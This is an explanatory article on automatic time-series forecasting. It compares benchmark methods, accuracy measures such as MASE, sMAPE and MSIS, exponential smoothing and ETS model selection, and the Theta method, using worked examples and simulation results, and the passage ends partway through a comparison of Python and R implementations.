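# Automatic time-series forecasts in forecasting tournaments: auto ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the M4 meta-learning method compared

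## Forecasting tournaments, benchmark forecasts and accuracy measures

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a monthly interest rate or a country's yearly output. Time-series forecasting estimates future values from past ones. In an automatic method, a program selects a model, fits it to the past values and extrapolates without human help. Businesses run such programs on thousands of products at once. Researchers have compared them for decades in open competitions, and people who forecast political and economic events have used them as an aid.

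In the late 2010s, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that included four automatic methods. The random walk repeats the last observed value. Exponential smoothing, or ETS, averages past values, giving older ones less weight. Auto ARIMA fits an equation that links each value to recent values and recent forecast errors. M4-Meta, which its developers call FFORMA, averages the forecasts of several models, using weights learned from a large collection of other series.

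### Two kinds of tournament

In one kind of tournament, the organisers hand out many time series and ask entrants to forecast the next values of each. The best known are the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The first, in 1981, had seven participants. M3 had 3,003 series and M4 had 100,000. M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compares 61 methods on the M4 series. M4 was the first M competition to score prediction intervals as well as single-number forecasts.

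In the other kind of tournament, the organisers ask a question with a fixed list of possible answers, and participants divide 100% probability among them. Suppose a series runs 100, 104, 102, 108 before the forecast and 110, 107 after it. In an M competition, participants would forecast the last two values as numbers. The organisers of a question tournament might instead ask whether the next value will be below 105, between 105 and 109, or above 109, and a participant might answer 20%, 50% and 30%. The next value is 110, so this participant gave 30% to the correct answer. Such forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst.

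The two settings also differ in what a participant can know. Someone forecasting next month's oil price can read the news. The M4 organisers removed the names and dates from their series, and as Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) point out in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, this rules out using subject knowledge or judgement, or forecasting one series from another. Forecasts must rely on each series' own past, so M4 is a good test of automatic methods but gives little indication of how they would compare with an informed person.

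### Series, horizons and held-out data

A series has a trend if it rises or falls over the long run. It is seasonal if a pattern repeats over a fixed number of observations, the seasonal period: 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern, 24 for hourly data with a daily one. Lecture slides in the University of New Mexico's *Time series decomposition* keep cycles apart from seasons. A business cycle also has rises and falls, but of no fixed length, so a forecaster cannot simply copy the last one forward. The horizon is how many steps ahead the forecast reaches. M4 set it by the frequency of the data, as Castle and colleagues tabulate:

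| Frequency | Series | Seasonal period used in scoring | Horizon | Shortest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 12 | 18 | 42 |
| Weekly | 359 | 1 | 13 | 80 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 1 | 14 | 93 |
| Hourly | 414 | 24 | 48 | 700 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the total, so any average over all of M4 mostly reflects those three frequencies. Some yearly series have only 13 observations, which is very little data for estimating a model.

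The organisers withheld the values that followed each series and later compared the forecasts with them. Held-out data are necessary because a model can fit the past perfectly and still forecast badly. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, the size of the errors on the fitted data is not a reliable guide to the size of true forecast errors. In an extreme case, using the invented series, a cubic curve passes exactly through 100, 104, 102 and 108, but its next two values are 136 and 200, while the actual values were 110 and 107. M4 competitors who wanted to check their methods before submitting had to hold out some of the data they were given. Castle and colleagues did so by withholding a further stretch of each series, as long as the forecast horizon.

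"Automatic" means that nobody adjusts the method for each individual series, which would be impossible with 100,000 of them. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) follow the same rule in *Foundation or Formula*, a simulation study that compares classical methods with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google pretrained on a large collection of series. They run each classical method with its own automatic selection at the software's default settings. People still make some choices, but only once for all series. The programmer fixes which models the program may consider, and the user usually supplies the seasonal period. The user can get this period wrong. M4 labelled its series only "daily", "weekly" and so on, so competitors could not tell whether a daily series had five or seven observations a week. Castle and colleagues learned which periods the scoring used only after the competition had ended.

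### Four benchmark forecasts

A forecast error is hard to judge on its own, so forecasters compare it with the errors of a few forecasting rules so simple that any serious method should beat them.

The random walk forecast, also called the naive forecast, sets every future value equal to the last observed one. With $T$ past observations and a forecast $h$ steps ahead,

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T .$$

For the invented series it gives 108 and 108. The rule is the best possible one when the series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous value plus unpredictable noise with a mean of zero. The expected future change is then zero, and values before the last one add no useful information. Uncertainty grows with the horizon. If the noise in one step has standard deviation $\sigma$, the total noise over $h$ steps has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. The rule's weakness is that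 an unusual final observation carries over fully into every forecast. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, cites Steve Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no better than this rule.

The random walk with drift adds the average past change at each step:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_T + \frac{h}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-1}) = y_T + h\,\frac{y_T-y_1}{T-1}.$$

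The intermediate observations cancel in the sum of changes, so the result depends only on the first and last observations. Slides from the University of New Mexico describe the result as extending a straight line. The invented series rose by 8 over three steps, or 2.67 a step, which gives drift forecasts of 110.7 and 113.3. The first is very close to the actual value of 110, but the second is more than 6 above the actual value of 107 because the series fell while the forecast kept rising.

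The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last complete cycle. With seasonal period $m$,

$$\hat y_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m(k+1)},$$

where $k$ is the whole-number part of $(h-1)/m$. Next January's forecast is last January's value, and so is the forecast for the January after that. If the invented numbers were half-yearly readings, so that $m=2$, the forecasts would be 102 and 108. *Low-hanging fruit* gives the condition under which the rule is optimal: each observation depends only on the one a full cycle earlier, plus noise. All of these rules belong to the ARIMA family. The R Documentation's *rwf* page, from the manual of a widely used forecasting package, lists the random walk as ARIMA(0,1,0), with an optional drift term, and the seasonal naive as a purely seasonal version of the same thing. An automatic search over ARIMA models can therefore end at one of the benchmarks,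 and on some series it should.

Naive2, the reference method of M4, is the random walk with a seasonal adjustment around it. The procedure begins with a test for seasonality. Write $r_j$ for the correlation between the series and itself $j$ steps earlier. The test statistic is

$$R = \frac{T\,r_m^2}{1+2\sum_{j=1}^{m-1} r_j^2},$$

and the series counts as seasonal if a value that large would arise by chance at most 10% of the time, which means $R$ above about 2.71. The program then estimates an index for each season, divides the series by the indices, repeats the last adjusted value, and multiplies by the index of the month it is forecasting. Suppose the last observation is a December value of 120, December's index is 1.2 and January's is 0.9. The adjusted level is 100 and the January forecast is 90. Where the test finds nothing, and on all yearly data, Naive2 is just the random walk.

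Castle and colleagues object that the seasonality test is valid only if a series has no strong correlation at shorter lags. Nearly all M4 series do have strong correlation at those lags, because most of them wander slowly. The test therefore detects seasonality too often, and Naive2 sometimes adjusts for a pattern that does not exist. When they ran the test on the changes in the logarithm of each series instead, it detected seasonality less often, especially in the daily data.

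### Errors on a common scale

The natural measure of a forecast is its mean absolute error, the average size of its misses, but this cannot be compared between series. *Error measures*, from the same textbook as *Low-hanging fruit*, gives the example of an average miss of 15, which is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 units and very poor for one that sells 30. A competition over thousands of very different series therefore needs a measure without units.

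Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE. It divides the average miss on the held-out values by the average miss that the naive rule would have made on the past data:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\dfrac{1}{H}\displaystyle\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

$H$ is the horizon and $m$ the seasonal period, with $m=1$ for data without seasons. In the invented series the past changes are 4, −2 and 6, so the naive forecast's average absolute error on the past data is 4. The random walk forecast of 108 misses 110 by 2 and 107 by 1, an average of 1.5, so its MASE is 1.5/4 = 0.375. The drift forecast misses by 3.5 on average, so its MASE is 3.5/4 = 0.875.

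A forecast can have a MASE below 1 and still be less accurate than the naive forecast. The drift forecast has a MASE of 0.875, yet the random walk's error on the same two values was less than half as large. The denominator is the average size of past changes from one step to the next (or one cycle to the next), and future changes may be smaller or larger. A forecast 18 months ahead will usually miss by more than a one-step forecast does, so good methods often have a MASE above 1; *Error measures* quotes a 2011 comparison with values of 1.38 for monthly, 1.43 for quarterly and 2.28 for yearly data. Checking whether a method beat the naive forecast therefore requires computing the MASE of both.

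If the past repeats itself exactly from cycle to cycle, the denominator is zero and MASE is infinite. The denominator is also unstable when the history is short. With 24 monthly observations and a period of 12, it is the average of only 12 differences. On one of Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulated seasonal processes, its coefficient of variation was 0.33 with 24 observations, against 0.09 with 200. Steady percentage growth inflates MASE. If a series starts at 100 and grows by 10% a step for 50 observations, the next change is 1,067 but the average change over the history is only 216, so a random walk forecast has a MASE of 4.9 one step ahead. Castle and colleagues derive the general result that, on series with stable growth rates, the MASE of a random walk forecast rises very roughly in proportion to the length of the history.

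The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, takes its scale from the values themselves:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{\left(|y_{T+h}|+|\hat y_{T+h}|\right)/2}.$$

The sMAPE on the invented series is 1.38% for the random walk and 3.18% for the drift forecast. On the series that grows by 10% a step, it is about 9.5% for the random walk regardless of the length of the history, which is an advantage over MASE. Its designers wanted to fix the ordinary percentage error, which favours forecasts that are too low because it divides by the actual value alone. *Error measures* shows this with a die. The average roll is 3.5, but forecasting 3.5 every time gives an average percentage error of 71%, while forecasting 2 every time gives 52%.

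The repair introduced the opposite fault, because for misses of equal size sMAPE favours the forecast that is too high. If the actual value is 10, a forecast of 9 has a symmetric error of 10.5% and a forecast of 11 has one of 9.5%. The name still misleads people, and *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) wrongly describes the measure as treating positive and negative errors equally. When the actual value is zero, any forecast above zero has an error of 200%, whether it is 1 or 1,000. sMAPE also depends on where the zero of the scale lies. Adding 900 to every number in the invented series, forecasts included, leaves MASE at 0.375 but lowers sMAPE from 1.38% to 0.15%, although the forecasts are no better.

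Hyndman and Koehler recommended against every measure that the first M competition and M3 had used, sMAPE among them, since all of them could become infinite, undefined or misleading on ordinary data. M4 kept sMAPE anyway, put MASE beside it, and joined the two in the overall weighted average, OWA:

$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}}{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\overline{\text{MASE}}}{\overline{\text{MASE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right).$$

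The bars denote averages over all series. Naive2 has an OWA of exactly 1, and lower is better. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) gives an example from the M4 data in which a method has a MASE of 1.63 and an sMAPE of 12.65%, against 1.91 and 13.56% for Naive2. The ratios are 0.85 and 0.93, so the OWA is 0.89. The method is thus about 11% more accurate than Naive2, where the 11% is the average of its percentage improvements in MASE and sMAPE.

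M4 averages the errors over all series before dividing by the Naive2 average, according to the formula in *Forecasting with sktime* (2020), which replicated M4 with open-source software. Series with large scaled errors therefore count for more. Suppose a method has a MASE of 0.5 on one series where Naive2 has 1, and a MASE of 6 on another where Naive2 has 5. It halved the error on the first series and raised it by a fifth on the second, and most people would call that a good result. But the averages are 3.25 for the method and 3 for Naive2, so the ratio is 1.08 and the method scores worse than Naive2.

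### Medians, means and the all-zero forecast

MASE and sMAPE are both based on absolute errors, and the expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median of the distribution of outcomes. Raising a forecast slightly reduces the error for every outcome above it and increases the error by the same amount for every outcome below it, so the expected error stops falling once half the probability lies on either side. The expected squared error is lowest at the mean, because moving the forecast changes a squared error more when the miss is large. The median and mean coincide if the distribution is symmetric, but they can be far apart if it is skewed.

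Intermittent demand, where most periods have no sales, is the standard example of absolute and squared error ranking forecasts differently. If a spare part sells 5 units in 30% of weeks and none in the rest, its mean weekly sales are 1.5 and its median weekly sales are 0. Forecasting zero has a lower expected absolute error than forecasting 1.5 (1.5 compared with 2.1), but a warehouse that ordered by the zero forecast would never have the part in stock. Forecasting 1.5 has the lower expected squared error, at 5.25 compared with 7.5 for zero.

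Ebrahim and El-Kotory ran this contest on simulated series with nearly the same numbers, with sales in 30% of periods and an average sale of 5 units. They scored the forecasts by MASE and by RMSSE, which is like MASE but squares the errors in both the numerator and the denominator and takes the square root of the ratio. The ranges cover four lengths of history, from 24 to 200 observations. A negative mean error, here on the same scale as MASE, means that the forecasts were too low on average.

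| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Scaled mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every period | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| Mean of the history | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
| Auto ARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 | −0.05 to −0.03 |
| TimesFM-3, median forecast | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its deciles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |

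The all-zero forecast has the lowest MASE at every length, ahead of auto ARIMA and Google's TimesFM-3 network. The two TimesFM-3 rows use the same predicted distribution, but one reports its median and the other its mean. On MASE, the median scores more than 20% better than the classical methods, while the mean scores about the same as them. Judging by MASE alone, a reader would credit the network with skill at intermittent demand that it does not have.

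None of this affects the M4 rankings, because M4 contains no intermittent series, but it matters to anyone who forecasts counts of rare events, such as spare parts orders or border incidents. *Error measures* advises against judging such forecasts by mean absolute error or rescaled versions of it, including MASE, and suggests squared error, which the mean minimises. The other remedy is to forecast a probability distribution instead of a single number.

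### Scoring intervals

A 95% prediction interval is a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$ that should contain the outcome 95 times in 100. M4 scored intervals with the mean scaled interval score, MSIS. For an interval that should miss with probability $\alpha$,

$$\text{MSIS}=\frac{\dfrac1H\displaystyle\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left((U_h-L_h)+\frac2\alpha\,(L_h-y_{T+h})^{+}+\frac2\alpha\,(y_{T+h}-U_h)^{+}\right)}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|},$$

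where $(x)^{+}$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The denominator is the one in MASE. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty for each outcome outside it, in proportion to the distance. M4 used $\alpha=0.05$, which makes the penalty 40 times the distance. Hyndman (2017), in *M4 Forecasting Competition update*, welcomed the measure because it penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss.

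On the invented series, an interval from 102 to 114 at both steps contains the actual values, 110 and 107. Its width is 12 and the scale is 4, so the MSIS is 3. An interval from 106 to 109 has a width of only 3, but 110 lies one unit above it, which adds a penalty of 40 at that step. The average over the two steps is (43 + 3)/2 = 23, and the MSIS is 5.75, nearly twice as bad as that of the interval four times as wide.

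The penalty factor of 40 gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the limits they actually believe. Raising the lower limit by one small unit narrows the interval by one unit, but it adds 40 units to the penalty whenever the outcome falls below the limit. The gain and the expected loss balance when the probability of falling below the limit is 1/40, or 2.5%, which is the share that a 95% interval should leave on each side.

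Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals, can be gamed. *Error measures* describes how a forecaster can reach 80% by giving enormous intervals four times out of five and a very narrow one the fifth time. The M4 organisers evaluated the intervals by mean scaled interval score (MSIS) and published the gap between each method's coverage and 95% as a supplement.

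## Exponential smoothing with automatic model selection

Exponential smoothing lies between the random walk forecast, which uses only the last observation, and an average of the whole history, in which a value from ten years ago counts as much as last month's. In *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008) date these methods to the 1950s and call them the most popular forecasting methods in business and industry. For decades they were only rules for calculating a forecast. Automatic choice among them became possible only after statisticians found probability models behind the rules. The two key papers on these models appeared in 1997 and 2002.

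### Simple exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing keeps one number, the level $\ell$, and updates it with each observation:

$$\ell_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1},\qquad \hat y_{T+h}=\ell_T .$$

The smoothing weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the forecast is the same at every horizon. Substituting the equation into itself gives the weight on each past value: $\alpha$ on the last observation, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on the one before, $\alpha(1-\alpha)^2$ on the one before that, and so on. The method is the random walk when $\alpha=1$, and the level stays at its starting value when $\alpha=0$.

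For the invented series 100, 104, 102, 108, a smoothing weight of 0.3 and a starting level of 100 give:

| Observation | Calculation | New level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 100 | 100 |
| 104 | 0.3 × 104 + 0.7 × 100 | 101.2 |
| 102 | 0.3 × 102 + 0.7 × 101.2 | 101.44 |
| 108 | 0.3 × 108 + 0.7 × 101.44 | 103.41 |

The forecast for both future steps is 103.4. The actual values were 110 and 107, so the misses are 6.6 and 3.6, and the MASE is about 1.27, compared with 0.375 for the random walk. Smoothing's error was more than three times as large because the series was rising and an average of past values lags behind a rise. The starting level and the first observation, both 100, still carry a third of the weight in this forecast.

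In practice, a program chooses the weight that minimizes the squared one-step errors on the past data. If the starting level stays at 100, the best weight for these four observations is about 0.69. The forecast is then 106.2 and the MASE 0.58, which is much better but still worse than the random walk. The estimated weight is often high on real series that wander, too. The University of New Mexico lecture slides *Exponential smoothing* fit the method to Algeria's exports as a share of GDP and get a weight of 0.84. When exports fell from 46.2% of GDP in 1961 to 19.8% in 1962, the level fell from 45.1 to 23.8.

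### Trends and damped trends

Holt's method adds a second number, the slope $b$, which is the current estimate of the change per step:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t&=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}),\\
b_t&=\beta^*(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})+(1-\beta^*)b_{t-1},\\
\hat y_{T+h}&=\ell_T+h\,b_T .
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the level is 100 and the slope is 2, so the forecast for the next value is 102. The actual value is 106. With $\alpha=0.5$, the new level is 104, halfway between the forecast and the actual value. The level has risen by 4, so with $\beta^*=0.2$ the new slope is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. The next two forecasts are 106.4 and 108.8.

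Holt's forecast is a straight line that never ends. According to the textbook section *Trend methods*, experience shows that such lines tend to be too high, especially at long horizons, and in 1985 Gardner and McKenzie introduced a parameter that flattens them. In the damped trend method, a number $\phi$ below 1 shrinks the slope at every step:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=\ell_T+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_T ,$$

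and $\phi b_{t-1}$ replaces $b_{t-1}$ in both updating equations. With a slope of 2 and $\phi=0.9$, the forecast 12 steps ahead is 12.9 above the level, where Holt's would be 24 above it. However long the horizon, the rise never exceeds $\phi b_T/(1-\phi)$, here 18. Programs usually keep $\phi$ between 0.8 and 0.98, so the total future rise is somewhere between 4 and 49 times the current slope.

Damping makes forecasts less accurate when a trend continues. The New Mexico slides fit three of these methods to Australia's population up to 2010 and test them on later years. Holt's method has a MASE of 0.55, and the damped trend has 0.75. Simple smoothing has 6.18, the same as a random walk, because its estimated weight is 1.00. Few series grow as steadily as population, so this example is close to the best case for an undamped trend.

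### Seasonal forms

Holt and Winters added a seasonal effect $s$ for each point in the cycle. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, write the additive version as

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t&=\alpha(y_t-s_{t-m})+(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}),\\
b_t&=\beta^*(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})+(1-\beta^*)b_{t-1},\\
s_t&=\gamma(y_t-\ell_{t-1}-b_{t-1})+(1-\gamma)s_{t-m},\\
\hat y_{T+h}&=\ell_T+h\,b_T+s_{T+h-m(k+1)},
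\end{aligned}$$

where $k$ is again the whole-number part of $(h-1)/m$. The first equation removes last year's seasonal effect before updating the level. The third compares the new observation with what level and slope alone would have given, and moves the seasonal effect towards that difference. If $\gamma=0$, the seasonal pattern stays as it was at the start.

The multiplicative version divides by the seasonal effect instead of subtracting it, and multiplies by it when forecasting. If a shop sells 100 units in an ordinary month and 120 in December, both versions describe the pattern equally well. If ordinary sales then double to 200, the additive version forecasts 220 for December and the multiplicative version forecasts 240. According to the New Mexico slides, combining a damped trend with multiplicative seasonality is often the single most accurate method for seasonal data.

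A seasonal model for monthly data needs 12 starting effects and updates each one only once a year. With two years of data, each effect is based on two observations.

### ETS models and their labels

All these rules give a single number for each future step. To get intervals, or to compare rules on an equal footing, a forecaster needs a probability model. For simple smoothing, write $\varepsilon_t=y_t-\ell_{t-1}$ for the one-step error. Rearranging the updating equation then gives

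$$y_t=\ell_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\alpha\varepsilon_t .$$

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, these two equations form a state-space model, which describes a random process that could have produced the data. The state is the unobserved part (here the level, in larger models also the slope and seasonal effects). One equation links the state to the observation, and the others describe how the state changes.

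The prediction intervals follow from the model, in which the error $h$ steps ahead has variance $\sigma^2[1+\alpha^2(h-1)]$. With $\alpha=1$ this is $h\sigma^2$, the random walk's variance. With $\alpha=0.3$ it is only $1.99\sigma^2$ at 12 steps, so the interval is 1.4 times as wide as at one step, compared with 3.5 times for a random walk. If the estimated $\alpha$ is too low for a wandering series, the forecast lags and the interval is too narrow to cover the lag. For some larger models, which have no such formula, the program simulates many future paths and takes percentiles.

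The error can also be proportional to the level, as in $y_t=\ell_{t-1}(1+\varepsilon_t)$. With the same smoothing weights, this model gives the same point forecasts as the additive-error model, but its prediction intervals widen as the level rises.

ETS stands for error, trend and season, and a model's label lists them in that order. The codes are N for none, A for additive, Ad for additive damped and M for multiplicative.

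| Label | Usual name |
|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | Simple exponential smoothing |
| ETS(A,A,N) | Holt's linear trend |
| ETS(A,Ad,N) | Damped trend |
| ETS(A,A,A) | Additive Holt–Winters |
| ETS(M,A,M) | Multiplicative Holt–Winters with proportional errors |

Hyndman and Khandakar count 30 exponential smoothing models, from five kinds of trend, three of seasonality and two of error. The New Mexico slides advise against multiplicative trends, which leaves 18. Three of these combine additive errors with multiplicative seasonality and can fail numerically because their equations divide by a state that may be close to zero. Only the six fully additive models can be used for a series with zeros or negative values.

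For quarterly Australian holiday trips, the slides' program chooses ETS(M,N,M) with $\alpha=0.36$ and $\gamma=0.001$. In this model, errors grow with the level, there is no trend, and each quarter differs from the level by a percentage that has hardly changed in two decades.

### Fitting and choosing a model

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a model with given parameters. The program searches for the smoothing weights and starting states that make it as large as possible. Hyndman and Khandakar give the quantity to minimise, which is minus twice the log-likelihood apart from a constant:

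$$L^*=T\log\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t^2\Big)+2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log|r_t| .$$

For additive errors, $r_t=1$, so the second sum vanishes and maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the squared one-step errors. For multiplicative errors, $r_t$ is the one-step forecast and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error as a fraction of it. The second sum converts these fractions back into the units of the data. Without it, the comparison would favour models with multiplicative errors simply because fractions are small numbers. Many older programs set the starting states by a rule of thumb. Hyndman and Khandakar estimate them together with the weights and report that this often improves the forecasts substantially.

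Likelihood alone cannot choose the model, since a form with more parameters nearly always fits the past better. Hyndman and Khandakar consider testing each form on held-out data, but a single series usually gives too few held-out errors for a reliable choice. Squared error also cannot separate additive from multiplicative errors when the point forecasts are identical. Automatic ETS therefore adds a penalty for parameters. The score is the corrected Akaike information criterion, AICc, which the forecasting software company Nixtla gives in the documentation of its Python library StatsForecast:

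$$\text{AICc}=L^*+2k+\frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}.$$

The textbook section *Estimation and model selection* defines $k$ as the number of smoothing weights and starting states, plus one for the error variance. The AICc's correction for small samples is negligible on long series but grows very large as $k$ approaches the series length $T$.

The automatic procedure fits every form that suits the data, keeps the one with the lowest AICc, and uses it to produce forecasts and intervals. For monthly Australian sales of corticosteroid drugs, for example, ETS(M,Ad,M) has an AICc of 5,519 and ETS(A,A,A) has one of 5,589, so the procedure selects the damped multiplicative form. Only differences between AICc scores on the same series are meaningful.

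On long series, according to the New Mexico slides, minimising the uncorrected AIC amounts to minimising the squared error one step ahead. This is a limitation for a forecaster who needs values 18 months ahead, because a slope that slightly improves the one-step forecast can make the 18-month forecast much worse.

### The Theta method

The Theta method won the M3 competition, as the lecture slides *The Theta Method* (2020) note, and it looks at first like a different idea altogether. It starts from a seasonally adjusted series $X_t$ and builds new series, called theta lines, by multiplying the curvature of the original by a number $\theta$:

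$$\nabla^2 Y_{t,\theta}=\theta\,\nabla^2X_t ,$$

where $\nabla^2$ is the change in the change from one step to the next. With $\theta=0$ there is no curvature left, and the theta line is the straight trend line through the data. With $\theta=2$ every bend doubles. The standard method extends the straight line, forecasts the $\theta=2$ line by simple exponential smoothing, and averages the two forecasts with equal weights.

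For the invented series, the trend line rises by 2.2 a step, with values 100.2, 102.4, 104.6 and 106.8. The $\theta=2$ line is twice the data minus the trend line, which gives 99.8, 105.6, 99.4 and 109.2. Averaging the two lines gives back the original series.

Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, showed that several pages of algebra in the original description reduce to something much simpler: simple exponential smoothing with drift. The documentation of the Python library statsmodels, in statsmodels' *The Theta Model*, gives the forecast, which for $\theta=2$ is

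$$\hat y_{T+h}=\ell_T+\frac{\hat b_0}{2}\left[h-1+\frac1\alpha-\frac{(1-\alpha)^T}{\alpha}\right].$$

Here $\ell_T$ is the ordinary smoothed level and $\hat b_0$ is the slope of the trend line. The forecast rises by half the fitted slope at each step, and the terms in $\alpha$ partly correct for the way smoothing lags behind a trending series. With $\alpha=0.3$ and a starting level of 100, the forecasts for the invented series are 106.2 and 107.3, and the MASE is 0.51, compared with 1.27 for plain smoothing with the same weight. Like damping, halving the slope is a cautious compromise between no trend and a full one, although the Theta line never levels off.

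The *Theta method* page in the manual for fable, an R forecasting package, describes handling seasonal data with the same kind of seasonality test and adjustment as Naive2. Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016), in *Models for optimising the theta method*, later replaced the fixed value of 2 with an estimated one and let the long-term line change as new data arrive.

Theta's weak point is its seasonal adjustment. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) simulated series whose seasonal pattern drifts from year to year. Theta's MASE was 1.94 with 48 monthly observations and 4.16 with 200, while the seasonal naive forecast stayed close to 1. Longer histories made Theta worse because the adjustment estimates one fixed pattern from all the years. A user can spot the problem by plotting each year as a separate line over the same 12 months. If the peaks move, seasonal naive or an ETS model with a large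 $\gamma$ is the better choice.

### Two years of monthly data

The most serious failure of automatic ETS occurs on short seasonal series, and the AICc formula shows why. A fully additive monthly model, ETS(A,A,A), has three smoothing weights, a starting level, a starting slope and 11 free seasonal effects (the twelfth follows because they sum to zero). With the error variance, that makes 17 parameters. Simple smoothing has three: one weight, one starting level and the variance. With 24 observations, the small-sample term for the seasonal model is

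$$\frac{2\times17\times18}{24-17-1}=102,$$

and for simple smoothing it is 24/20 = 1.2. The ordinary penalties add 34 and 6. The seasonal model must therefore improve $L^*$ by 128.8, which means dividing the sum of squared one-step errors by $e^{128.8/24}$, or about 214.

The hurdle falls quickly as years accumulate:

| Monthly observations | Small-sample term, 17 parameters | Small-sample term, 3 parameters | Required reduction in squared errors |
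|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 102 | 1.2 | 214-fold |
| 36 | 34 | 0.8 | 5.5-fold |
| 48 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 96 | 7.8 | 0.3 | 1.4-fold |

Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested this on 200 series from an ETS(A,A,A) process, so the correct model was among the candidates. The seasonal swing was 10 on either side of a level near 100, and the noise had a standard deviation of 2. On these data, the true model's squared one-step errors are about a fifth of a random walk's, which is a large gain but far less than 214-fold. Given 24 observations and the correct seasonal period, AutoETS, the automatic routine in StatsForecast, chose simple exponential smoothing, which has no seasonal component, for all 200 series, with additive errors for 117 and multiplicative errors for 83. Its mean MASE over the next 12 months was 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive method, which estimates no parameters.

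R's `ets` function had a MASE of 3.30 on the same series, so this failure does not come from a programming fault. It also does not depend on one particular choice of parameters. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory drew the parameters at random for each series, AutoETS still had about twice the error of seasonal naive. Auto ARIMA fails on two cycles for a related reason. With 48 observations, AutoETS chose a seasonal form for every series and had a MASE of 0.74, against 1.11 for seasonal naive. It did so despite finding the true label, ETS(A,A,A), for only 40 of the 200 series, which suggests that having some seasonal component mattered far more than having exactly the right one.

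Lowering the penalty would not fully solve the problem, because the penalty reflects a real shortage of data. *Know your time series*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, gives 17 months as the minimum for exponential smoothing with monthly seasonality and says that noisy series need much more. At 17 observations, the AICc formula for the 17-parameter model has a negative denominator, and even at 19 the small-sample term is 612. In *Minimum sample size requirements for seasonal forecasting models*, Hyndman and Kostenko (2007) stress that meeting the minimum does not ensure adequate estimates, and that no simple rule exists because the amount of data needed depends on the noise.

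The warning sign is a flat forecast and a chosen label ending in N, although the data have an obvious yearly pattern. The first remedy to try is seasonal naive, but it is not always an improvement. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also cut 1,000 real monthly M4 series down to their last 24 observations. AutoETS had a MASE of 1.13 on these and seasonal naive 1.31, so on ordinary business and economic data the flat forecast was better on average. Seasonal naive is worth using when the seasonal swing is large compared with the noise and any trend, which a plot of the two years on top of each other will show. A post by Hyndman, reprinted on R-bloggers as *Fitting models to short time series*, suggests describing the season with a few sine and cosine waves instead. One pair of waves takes two parameters, whereas separate monthly effects take 11.

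### When two programs disagree

ETS models have no formula for the best parameters, so every program relies on a numerical search, and a search can stop in the wrong place. Ebrahim and El-Kotory ran StatsForecast's AutoETS in Python and `ets` from the R package that Hyndman and Khandakar describe on the same series, here the ones with a drifting seasonal pattern. The table gives the mean MASE over 12 months:

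| Monthly observations | Seasonal naive | AutoETS (Python) | `ets` (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.029 | 3.602 | 3.949 |
| 48 | 1.021 | 1.720 | 1.765 |
| 96 | 1.005 | 2.407 | 1.044 |
| 200 | 1.053 | 1.085 | 1.056 |

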